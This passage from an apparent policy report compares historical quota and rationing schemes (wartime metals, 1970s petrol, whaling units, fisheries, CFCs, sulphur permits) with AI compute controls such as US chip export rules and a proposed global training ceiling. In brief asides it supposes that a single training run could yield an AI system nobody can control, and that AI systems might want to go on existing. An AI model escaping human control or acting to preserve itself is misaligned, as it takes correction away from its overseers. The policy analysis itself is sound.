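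Many historians have praised the Controlled Materials Plan as the measure that won the war of production. American munitions output rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, looked at monthly figures and found that most of the increase came too early for the plan to have caused it. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production had peaked the month before, and aluminium production peaked three months later. Contractors did not use all their metal allotments, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce.

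Landon-Lane and Rockoff also point out that the plan controlled less than the one it replaced. The earlier plan covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and the board tried to decide how much each manufacturer could buy. Under the new plan, the board set totals for three metals and left most of the detail to agencies and contractors. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no clear effect on output, though they do not rule out a small gain in efficiency.

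### Petrol in the 1970s

President Nixon froze American prices in August 1971, and controls on oil prices lasted almost ten years. In November 1973, after Arab producers imposed an embargo, Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which ordered the president to allocate oil as well as control its price. The act listed nine objectives, including fair distribution, economic efficiency and the survival of small refiners, and Congress recognised that some of them conflicted. *After the EPAA* (O'Donnell and Glassman, 1981) describes the central rule, which made suppliers keep serving the customers they had served in an earlier base period.

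By February 1974 the United States had about 9% less petrol than it would normally have used. If every area had shared the shortage equally, most drivers could have coped by making fewer trips. In *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026) use a survey from that month to show how uneven the shortage was. More than 90% of the stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting sales, compared with none in Idaho, Montana, Utah, Wyoming or Hawaii.

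Albrecht and colleagues mainly blame the price ceiling. Without one, a shortage in Connecticut would have raised prices there and attracted petrol from Idaho. Under the ceiling, a supplier earned the same everywhere, so a difference of one cent a gallon in delivery costs could fill one market and leave another nearly empty. The ceiling can't fully explain the February figures, because allocation rules in force since January also kept petrol from moving. But supplies were uneven before the rules took effect. In 1973 Senator Walter Mondale argued for compulsory allocation, testifying that more than 150 independent stations had closed in Minnesota.

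By one estimate, having too little petrol cost Americans about 2% of their normal spending on it, and having it in the wrong places cost a further 2–18%. The range is wide because nobody knows how much drivers in the areas with the worst shortages would have paid for a few more gallons. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, calculated that for every dollar the price controls transferred from sellers to buyers, buyers lost $1.16 through waiting and changing how they bought petrol.

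The queues returned in 1979, after the revolution in Iran cut the country's oil production. *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979* (Verleger, 1979) found that American refineries made almost as much fuel that spring as a year earlier. But the amount of petrol reaching the market fell by 6%, partly because companies were storing more. The Department of Energy had urged them to build up stocks. Its price rules also made this profitable, since a refiner that held petrol until its crude oil costs rose could sell it at a higher permitted price.

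The department also made the fifteen largest refiners sell crude oil to smaller ones, many of which could make little or no petrol from it. Verleger estimates that this reduced petrol output by 50,000 to 100,000 barrels a day. Farmers and emergency services had priority, so ordinary stations received only 80–90% of the previous year's supply. Most of the economists who discussed his paper agreed that the allocation system had made the shortage worse, but they disagreed about the stocks, which Arthur Okun thought were a prudent precaution when future supplies were so uncertain.

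President Carter began phasing out the price ceilings in June 1979. Arrow and Kalt, in *Why Oil Prices Should Be Decontrolled*, noted that Congress might still extend the controls beyond their planned end in 1981. President Reagan instead abolished most of the remaining controls eight months early, on 28 January 1981. He did so, according to his *Statement on Signing Executive Order 12287* (1981), because they held down American production and increased both consumption and dependence on imports. Nine members of Congress, three states and several unions sued to keep the controls, but a federal court refused to suspend his order. Petrol prices peaked that spring, and the queues did not return.

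The wartime plan has a better reputation partly because it had an easier task. The metals it allocated were becoming plentiful, while oil supplies had been cut twice. The design also differed. In wartime the government was buying the munitions itself, so it could cancel a programme when steel was short, and it recalculated allotments every quarter. The 1970s rules allocated petrol according to where people had needed it years earlier. They also rationed suppliers but not drivers. Although the government printed billions of petrol coupons in 1974, it never issued them, so drivers competed for petrol by queuing.

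### The blue whale unit

In the 1930–31 season, whaling companies produced 3.6 million barrels of whale oil in the Antarctic, and the price collapsed. Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, describes how they then agreed on a quota for each expedition to keep up the price. Companies could trade these quotas. Production stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 million barrels until 1937, when Germany and Japan began whaling there on a large scale.

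To set one quota for several species, whaling companies counted whales in "blue whale units", based on how much oil each species gave. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. When governments set up the International Whaling Commission after the Second World War, it kept this measure and at first limited the whole Antarctic catch to 16,000 units a year.

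Whaling fleets could fill the limit with any mixture of species. When blue whales became rare, a fleet could rely mainly on fin whales and still kill every blue whale it found. As fin whales declined too, whalers turned to sei whales. A separate limit for each species would have stopped the killing of blue whales while the other species were still common.

At first the commission did not divide the limit among countries or companies, so each fleet tried to catch as much as possible before the limit was reached. Owners bought more and faster boats, and the season shrank from about four months in 1946–47 to about two in the early 1950s. Because they had paid for these boats, owners then resisted lower limits. The commission cut the total to 10,000 units for 1963–64 and 4,500 for 1965–66, and abandoned the unit in 1972. By then the number of Antarctic blue whales had fallen from more than 200,000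 to a few hundred.

### Soviet whaling

The catch figures the commission relied on were also false. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, used secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers to reconstruct what Soviet fleets had caught. They estimate that the fleets killed 534,119 whales worldwide and failed to report 178,726 of them. The table shows some of the differences for the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986.

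| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue (including pygmy blue) | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the illegal Soviet whale catch to state production targets, which planners often set without considering how many whales were left. National inspectors sailed with most fleets, but *Soviet Illegal Whaling* explains that they mainly helped the crews meet those targets. Captains were therefore subject to both a legal catch limit and Moscow's production target, but only the production target affected their careers.

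The false figures also led to bad rules. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed many small female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. To encourage them to catch more females, which were already badly depleted, it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 metres to 9.2.

The Soviet Union resisted international observers on its whaling ships for years, and its large-scale cheating stopped soon after they came aboard in 1972. Japan also falsified some sperm whale data, though on a smaller scale.

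In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The last Soviet fleet stopped in 1987, partly because it was expensive to run. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts minke whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Industrial whaling in the Antarctic has ended, however, and the humpbacks that breed off Brazil have recovered from a few hundred in the 1950s to about 25,000. Antarctic blue whales are still at a small fraction of their original number.

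### Catch shares in fisheries

Fishing fleets have raced one another in the same way. By the early 1990s Alaska's halibut fishery had so many boats that they could catch the year's limit in two or three days. Crews went out in dangerous weather and landed so much fish at once that most of it had to be frozen.

In 1995 the US government gave each boat owner a percentage of the yearly halibut catch and let owners sell these shares. An owner with a guaranteed share gains nothing by fishing faster than others, and the season grew to about eight months. Economists call such rights catch shares, or individual transferable quotas if owners can trade them. New Zealand and Iceland manage most of their fishing this way.

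Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested whether transferable quotas protect fish. They collected catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted transferable quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its recorded peak. By 2003, collapse was about half as common in fisheries with transferable quotas as in the others. They estimated that if all fisheries had adopted transferable quotas from 1970, about 9% would have been in collapse by 2003, compared with the actual 27%.

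Most of the 121 fisheries were in rich countries with good scientific advice and strict enforcement, and some may have been healthier to begin with, so they were not a random sample. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing similar species and ecosystems and following the same fisheries over time. Their measure is also imperfect, because catches can fall when managers protect a stock or buyers lose interest in it.

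Later studies of fish stocks found smaller benefits. Essington (2010) examined North American fisheries before and after they introduced catch shares. Catches became steadier and closer to their limits, but fish stocks did not generally grow. Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012) compared stocks around the world and found that those with catch shares were less often overfished, but not clearly more abundant. Much of the protection seems to come from a well-enforced limit on the total catch, which catch shares make easier for the industry to accept.

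Catch shares also affect who profits from fishing. Most governments gave them free to existing boat owners, and fishers who came later have had to buy or lease them. In British Columbia, some halibut crews have paid most of the value of their catch to people who own quota but no longer fish. Small ports have lost boats as owners sold their shares to larger companies. Some governments limit how much quota one owner may hold, or reserve some quota for local communities.

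### The Montreal Protocol

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and consumption of the main CFCs by half within about a decade. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved, governments tightened the limit. Rich countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

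The whaling commission's blue whale unit weighted whales by how much oil they gave, regardless of how endangered they were. The Montreal Protocol similarly combines different chemicals under one limit, but it weights each by the ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11, so a company that switches from one to the other can't do more damage within the same limit.

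Every country has joined the treaty that limits CFCs, and several features made the limit easier to accept. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so countries had to join to keep buying and selling them. Poorer countries had about ten more years to comply, and since 1991 richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones convert their factories.

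Production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Monitoring the air has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. They traced roughly half the increase to eastern China, where factories were secretly using the chemical to make foam. The Chinese authorities took action, and emissions soon fell.

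Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone a little, and many of the next generation, called hydrofluorocarbons, were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the agreement in 2016 to reduce those as well.

### Sulphur dioxide permits

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and harms people's lungs. In 1990 the US Congress capped these emissions at about half their 1980 level and created tradable permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. It gave power companies most of the permits for free, according to how much fuel they had burned in the late 1980s. The limits began in 1995 for the 110 dirtiest power stations and in 2000 for nearly all the others.

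Each station had to measure its emissions continuously and report them to the government. A company without enough permits paid an automatic fine of $2,000 per ton, several times what a permit usually cost, and had to make up the difference the next year. Almost every company complied. Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2005 and about 5 million in 2010, well below the final cap of 8.95 million.

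The US Acid Rain Program cost much less than industry had predicted, but permit trading explains only part of this. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to transport, so many power stations switched fuel. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan and colleagues, 2018) compared the scheme with a uniform standard that achieved the same total emissions, and found that the scheme saved about $200 million in 2002.

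They also found that trading raised the damage to health by about $2.4 billion in 2002 compared with no trading. All permits were equal, but a ton of sulphur dioxide does more harm where more people breathe it, and power stations in the West sold permits to stations in the more crowded East. The programme as a whole still did far more good than harm because total emissions fell so much.

The permit market later collapsed. As evidence grew that fine particles from sulphur dioxide killed many people, the government wanted much lower emissions. Congress had fixed the cap in law and did not change it, so regulators tried to tighten the limit through other rules. The prospect of stricter limits pushed the price of a permit to about $1,600 in 2005. A court overturned the new rules in 2008, and their replacement in 2011 used separate permits, so the original ones sold for less than a dollar at the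 2012 auction. The cap of 8.95 million tons remains in force, but by 2020 power stations were emitting less than a tenth of that.

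## How governments have already rationed chips and data centres

Several governments already decide who may buy AI chips or where companies may build data centres. They have done so to hold back a rival, protect an electricity grid or help local researchers, and none has set out to slow AI as a whole.

### America's plan to divide chips among countries

The broadest attempt to allocate compute was the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and sorted the world into three groups. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies from 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy unlimited chips for use in those countries. Officials would normally refuse sales to China and other countries under a US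 arms embargo. Every other country, from India to Poland, received a fixed allocation.

That allocation was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and a country could import about 50,000 of them. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit would have been about 22,000 chips. Officials would approve applications until a country reached its limit and then refuse them. A country that signed a security agreement with Washington could receive twice as much.

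The exemptions were much larger than the allocation. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which covered most universities and hospitals. According to the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that these purchases did not count against the host country's allocation. The cap mainly restricted buyers that America had not vetted. A country with two vetted companies could have imported 690,000 chips instead of 50,000.

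The White House wanted to keep "frontier training at home" and have the world's AI run "on American rails". It also wanted to stop hostile governments from using AI for weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The rule therefore required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen automatically as open-weight models improved.

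The rule would have shifted compute between countries without limiting the total. It did not restrict chip production or purchases inside the United States, so American companies could have bought whatever other countries could not. It also did not prevent large training runs in the capped countries. At the speed assumed earlier for the MIRI draft, a country's allocation of 50,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. But the allocation was fixed for three years while the world's stock of chips grew, so its share of that stock will fall from about 0.25% at the end of 2025 to about 0.1% at the end of 2026.

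### Why the plan never applied

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as the main reasons that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

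Industry had objected from the start. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes the head of a technology trade group, who warned that the rule would discourage other countries from using American technology. He also complained that the government had rushed it out without properly consulting companies.

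Some allies objected too. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, although goods move freely among all 27. Two European commissioners said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for America and not a security risk. Poland, which hosts American troops, also protested.

The government did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which older restrictions still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to clarify that Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips even when operating outside China (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to obtain chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

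### Licensed sales to China

America has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is still powerful enough to train advanced models. In January 2026 officials began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them.

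The new policy limited shipments of a chip to China to half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sales to China also could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) adds that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips.

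Licensing records are normally secret, but a congressional committee published some in November 2026. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that officials approved 879,868, about a quarter. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, doubted that officials had seriously reviewed the security risks. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions.

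Many of these chips never reached Chinese data centres because the Chinese government was also rationing them. It wanted companies to use Chinese chips and depend less on America. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was approving deliveries individually and that companies had to keep most of the chips America allowed them to buy outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter, but then stopped shipping them without saying why.

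The chips in Hong Kong equal about a fifth of the AI compute that ChinaTalk estimates China had in April. While they sit unused, they reduce the world's usable computing power, but only by about 1%. Refusing an export licence usually doesn't reduce it, because Nvidia can sell the chip to someone else.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The American licensing rule of November 2026 applies to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, above a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this threshold is less than half of what a buyer could have imported without a licence under Biden's plan.

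The rule applies to the data centre's operator as well as the exporter. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked sites, and one that already supplies Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days. If an operator will not say who its customers are, the exporter must assume that the operator is breaking the rule. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

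The United States has also brought back some of the sorting by country that it rejected in 2025. Licences were already required for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will reach prohibited users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates. In the five added countries, American-owned companies can still receive chips without a licence if suppliers report monthly. No country has a fixed allocation, so officials have more discretion than they would have had under Biden's plan.

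A court might still reject part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. It had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency explicit authority over rented chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

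Congress has also considered the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block large chip sales as it can block arms sales. In early December 2026, legislators were also weighing stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

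The November rule had some effect almost immediately. The Chinese company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design but have manufactured abroad, and Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments while they waited for licences. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres.

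Earlier chip controls had also hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Yet Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones, and nobody knows how close they would be without the controls.

Smuggling has weakened the controls but not cancelled them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. That figure is nearly three times what Biden's plan would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The estimate's range is wide, and China's total supply is uncertain, because smuggling is hidden. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth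 of Nvidia chips.

American controls have therefore reduced China's share of compute more clearly than the world's total. When Moonshot gives up rented chips, another customer can use them. In the long run the controls could increase the total, because they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

### Singapore's competition for megawatts

Singapore rationed data centres because it was short of land and clean electricity. Data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity when the government stopped approving new ones in 2019. The government ended the pause in January 2022 and in July invited companies to compete for about 60 megawatts of new capacity.

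Officials judged each proposal on its energy efficiency, plans to cut carbon emissions, and contribution to Singapore's economy and international connections. A new data centre could use at most 1.3 watts in total for every watt that reached its computers. In July 2023 the government provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts, somewhat more than it had offered, to four of the more than 20 applicants: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance.

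Singapore could have auctioned the capacity, which would have raised money and shown how much each company valued it. The competition instead let officials reward efficiency and economic benefits that a company might not pay for. It also required them to compare very different business plans, a task Hayek thought planners did badly. All the winners were large, established companies or partnerships that included one. In December 2025 the government opened another competition, for at least 200 megawatts, and asked applicants to get at least half their power from green sources.

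The pause limited computing in Singapore, but much of the construction moved a few kilometres across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor. Data-centre capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024, counting planned sites. Johor's data centres are now among those most affected by the American rule on rented chips.

### Ireland's grid and American ballots

In Ireland, data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2021. In November 2021, the energy regulator told grid operators to consider where a new data centre would be, whether it could generate its own power and whether it could use less when supplies were short. The national grid operator did not expect to connect any more data centres in the Dublin area until 2028.

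Ireland's restriction on new grid connections slowed data centre construction around Dublin but did not stop growth, because companies with existing contracts could keep expanding. Companies could also still build in other countries. By 2024 data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity. Some developers sought gas connections to generate power on site, which avoided the grid shortage but still produced emissions. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that allows new connections again. A new data centre must provide generation or storage to match its demand, and eventually meet 80% of its yearly use with additional renewable power from Ireland.

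American voters have imposed restrictions more directly. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and their measures would restrict construction.

When one town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it in another. If hundreds of towns refused, developers could run short of sites with enough power, and total data-centre capacity might grow more slowly. The November votes are too recent to show whether that will happen. Such restrictions also wouldn't single out dangerous AI, because a data centre that trains frontier models uses the same power and water as one that stores photographs.

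### Public compute for researchers

Some governments allocate compute to give more people access to it. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers time on government supercomputers and on services donated by companies. Applicants describe their projects, and reviewers choose which ones to support. The European Union lets researchers, start-ups and small companies apply for time, often free, on its public supercomputers.

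India subsidises private suppliers. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a target of 10,000 chips, and by late 2025 suppliers had offered about 38,000. The government pays up to 40% of an approved user's costs. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. If the chips had trained continuously at the speed assumed earlier, they could have completed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

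Officials who run these programmes must choose between projects, just as they would under a compute quota, but their mistakes harm applicants less. A university that India turns down can still rent chips at the market price, whereas a company that has used up its quota cannot legally buy more.

Public programmes are also small. Even if each of India's 38,000 chips were as fast as an H100, together they would equal about 2% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. While chips are scarce, some of the chips a government buys or rents would otherwise have gone to other customers. Over time, the added demand gives manufacturers a reason to produce more.

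## Which precedents apply to AI, and how a limit could be ended

The table compares four of the historical cases with a worldwide ceiling on the number of computing operations used in each training run, such as the one MIRI proposes.

| | China's birth limits | Soviet output targets | Blue whale unit | Montreal Protocol | AI training ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Births | Tonnes or square metres of goods | Whales, weighted by oil | Tonnes of chemicals, weighted by ozone damage | Operations per run |
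| Link between unit and harm | Disputed | None, since planners wanted output | Weak | Close | Loose, and getting looser |
| Producers | Hundreds of millions of families | Thousands of factories | A few dozen fleets at most | A small number of companies | Five leading developers, one main chipmaker |
| Substitutes | None | Few | Vegetable oils | New chemicals within years | Existing and specialised models, in part |
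| Who pays | Women, rural parents, girls | Consumers | Whaling companies and crews | Chemical makers and their customers | Developers, and people whom better models would have helped |
| Speed of change | Years to decades | Years | Years | Years | Months |
| When errors show | After a generation | Within a year or two | After a decade or more | Within several years | Too loose: perhaps after a disaster. Too strict: perhaps never |

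Few companies build frontier AI, just as few made CFCs in 1987, so a ceiling would be easier to negotiate and enforce than a rule that binds a billion people. But compute is a much worse unit for a limit than tonnes of CFCs, because nobody knows how much danger another 10^24 operations adds. Chemists could measure how much ozone a tonne of each chemical destroyed. The International Whaling Commission also had a poor unit, and it took well over a decade to cut its limit substantially. Training methods improve so quickly that an AI ceiling revised that slowly would become far too loose.

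Mistakes would also be harder to notice than in the 1970s, when American officials could soon tell from the queues at petrol stations that something was wrong. A training ceiling that was too high might look successful until a catastrophe happened, and if the ceiling was too low, people would miss discoveries without knowing it.

### Limits on births and limits on chips

Most of what people condemn in the one-child policy, such as forced abortions and sterilisations, has no counterpart in a limit on chips. A company barred from training a larger model loses money, and its customers go without a better product, but the limit doesn't interfere with anyone's body or family. The MIRI draft comes closest to personal coercion, because governments would question and watch researchers, though the restrictions would still be on their work.

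A chip limit is also easier to undo than China's limits on births. Developers could start larger training runs within months of the limit ending, whereas Chinese couples did not go on to have the children they had forgone once the rules were relaxed. Ending a chip limit would still not help anyone who had died waiting for a treatment that better AI would have found.

The analogy is much stronger for how China chose its number. The limit drew authority from Song Jian's doubtful projection. Later, the officials best placed to question the limit depended on it for their careers. An AI ceiling would also begin as a guess about a trend. If an agency's staff and budget then depended on the ceiling, and developers kept the relevant data secret, few people would be both able and willing to show it was wrong.

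China's leaders could have checked their population projections against a census, but an AI authority would have no comparable measure of danger. If nothing terrible happened under a ceiling, its supporters would credit the ceiling and its opponents would say there had never been a threat, much as demographers still argue over whether the one-child policy prevented 400 million births.

MIRI's team guards against part of this problem by describing its thresholds as guesses and letting the parties revise them. An authority could also be required to publish its assumptions alongside rival estimates. Chinese officials did not have to respond to the 1985 calculation that supported a two-child limit.

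The comparison would change if AI systems had interests of their own. A limit on chips would then help determine how many minds could exist at once and how fast they could think, making it much more like a limit on births. If governments carried out Plan A's threat to destroy each other's data centres, and the systems running there wanted to go on existing, the destruction would be a mass killing as well as an economic loss. But a pause might benefit such minds by giving people time to learn how to treat them before companies created billions of them.

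### Production targets and catch limits

Soviet planners set minimum output targets, which gave factories a reason to make useless goods. A safety ceiling doesn't create that incentive, but an order for companies to install a million H100-equivalents by a certain date could. Companies would buy whichever chips scored best in the official unit, even if those chips had too little memory to be useful.

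A limit on AI gives developers a reason to underreport, as Soviet whalers did. Catch limits and pollution limits are therefore better precedents. They worked best where someone outside the industry could check the figures, as foreign observers did on Soviet whaling ships and scientists did by measuring CFC-11 in the air.

Whale populations and the ozone layer can survive some violations of the limits that protect them. But if a single training run could produce a system that nobody can control, a compute ceiling might fail completely even if 99 out of 100 developers obeyed it. The pollution precedent is a more reliable guide for harms that add up, such as fraud or ordinary cyberattacks.

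### Whether AI has substitutes

The Montreal Protocol was easier to accept because people wanted cold food and spray cans, and other chemicals could supply both. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those substitute chemicals is the models that already exist. Reed, summarising an interview about a possible pause, describes a "product overhang", in which people have adopted current models so incompletely that society could spend years learning to use them better even if all new training stopped. Specialised systems for medicine or driving could also replace some general ones.

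These are weaker substitutes than the new refrigerants were. Chemists could remove the property that destroyed ozone and keep the one that cooled a refrigerator. In AI, the general ability that customers pay for is also what makes a model dangerous. A company that wants an AI to run a research project unaided cannot get the same service from last year's model.

A true substitute would be a capable system that people could prove is safe. Some researchers hope to extract the algorithms from a model's weights and check them mathematically, but many developers consider this impractical. DuPont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs, but no AI company has a provably safe system to sell yet.

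Existing models would still reduce the losses from a pause, especially at first. They would also give some companies a reason to support one, because a developer with a popular model could keep earning from it without paying to train a successor. Critics of pacing object to this protection from competition.

### How earlier agreements ended

Most plans for an AI limit cover how to end it in much less detail than how to start it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers what countries would want from the rules for raising a training ceiling. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, some weaker states have not, and no member can switch off another's chips.

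Finke examined eight comparable agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris climate agreement and the Montreal Protocol. None contains a test for deciding whether the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early. START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a 15-year term, and either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law generally lets a country leave only if all parties consent or if they evidently meant to allow it.

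A good condition for raising the ceiling would have four properties, in Finke's order of importance:

- Accuracy: it holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it.
- Sovereignty: countries can still leave if they change their minds about the risks.
- Verifiability: everyone can agree on whether it holds.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

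| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and social resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
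| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Finke recommends postponing the choice of condition, because none does well on everything. The ceiling would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out when development could safely continue. Its conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member countries would have to accept them. If the countries could not agree, they could extend the ceiling for two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer. They agreed on binding cuts two years later. Finke would impose the restrictions before the study, because AI changes much faster.

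A country could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to build one.

The plan is weak at the five-year mark because an extension needs agreement, and a country that wanted to resume the race could refuse. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members might be allowed to decide. A fixed ceiling on operations would also become looser each year as methods improved, so the new body would need the power to lower it as well as conditions for raising it.

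### Dates, safety tests and automatic increases

An expiry date puts the burden on people who want the limit to continue. Nobody had to vote to renew China's one-child policy, which outlasted its planned 30 years. Some people would consider an AI limit that lasted too long just as harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting when only the interests of people already alive are counted.

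An end date has no connection to safety, though, and companies can prepare for it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies might produce training data during a pause and use it later. If they expected the limit to lapse, they could also buy chips and plan their next training runs to start the day it ended.

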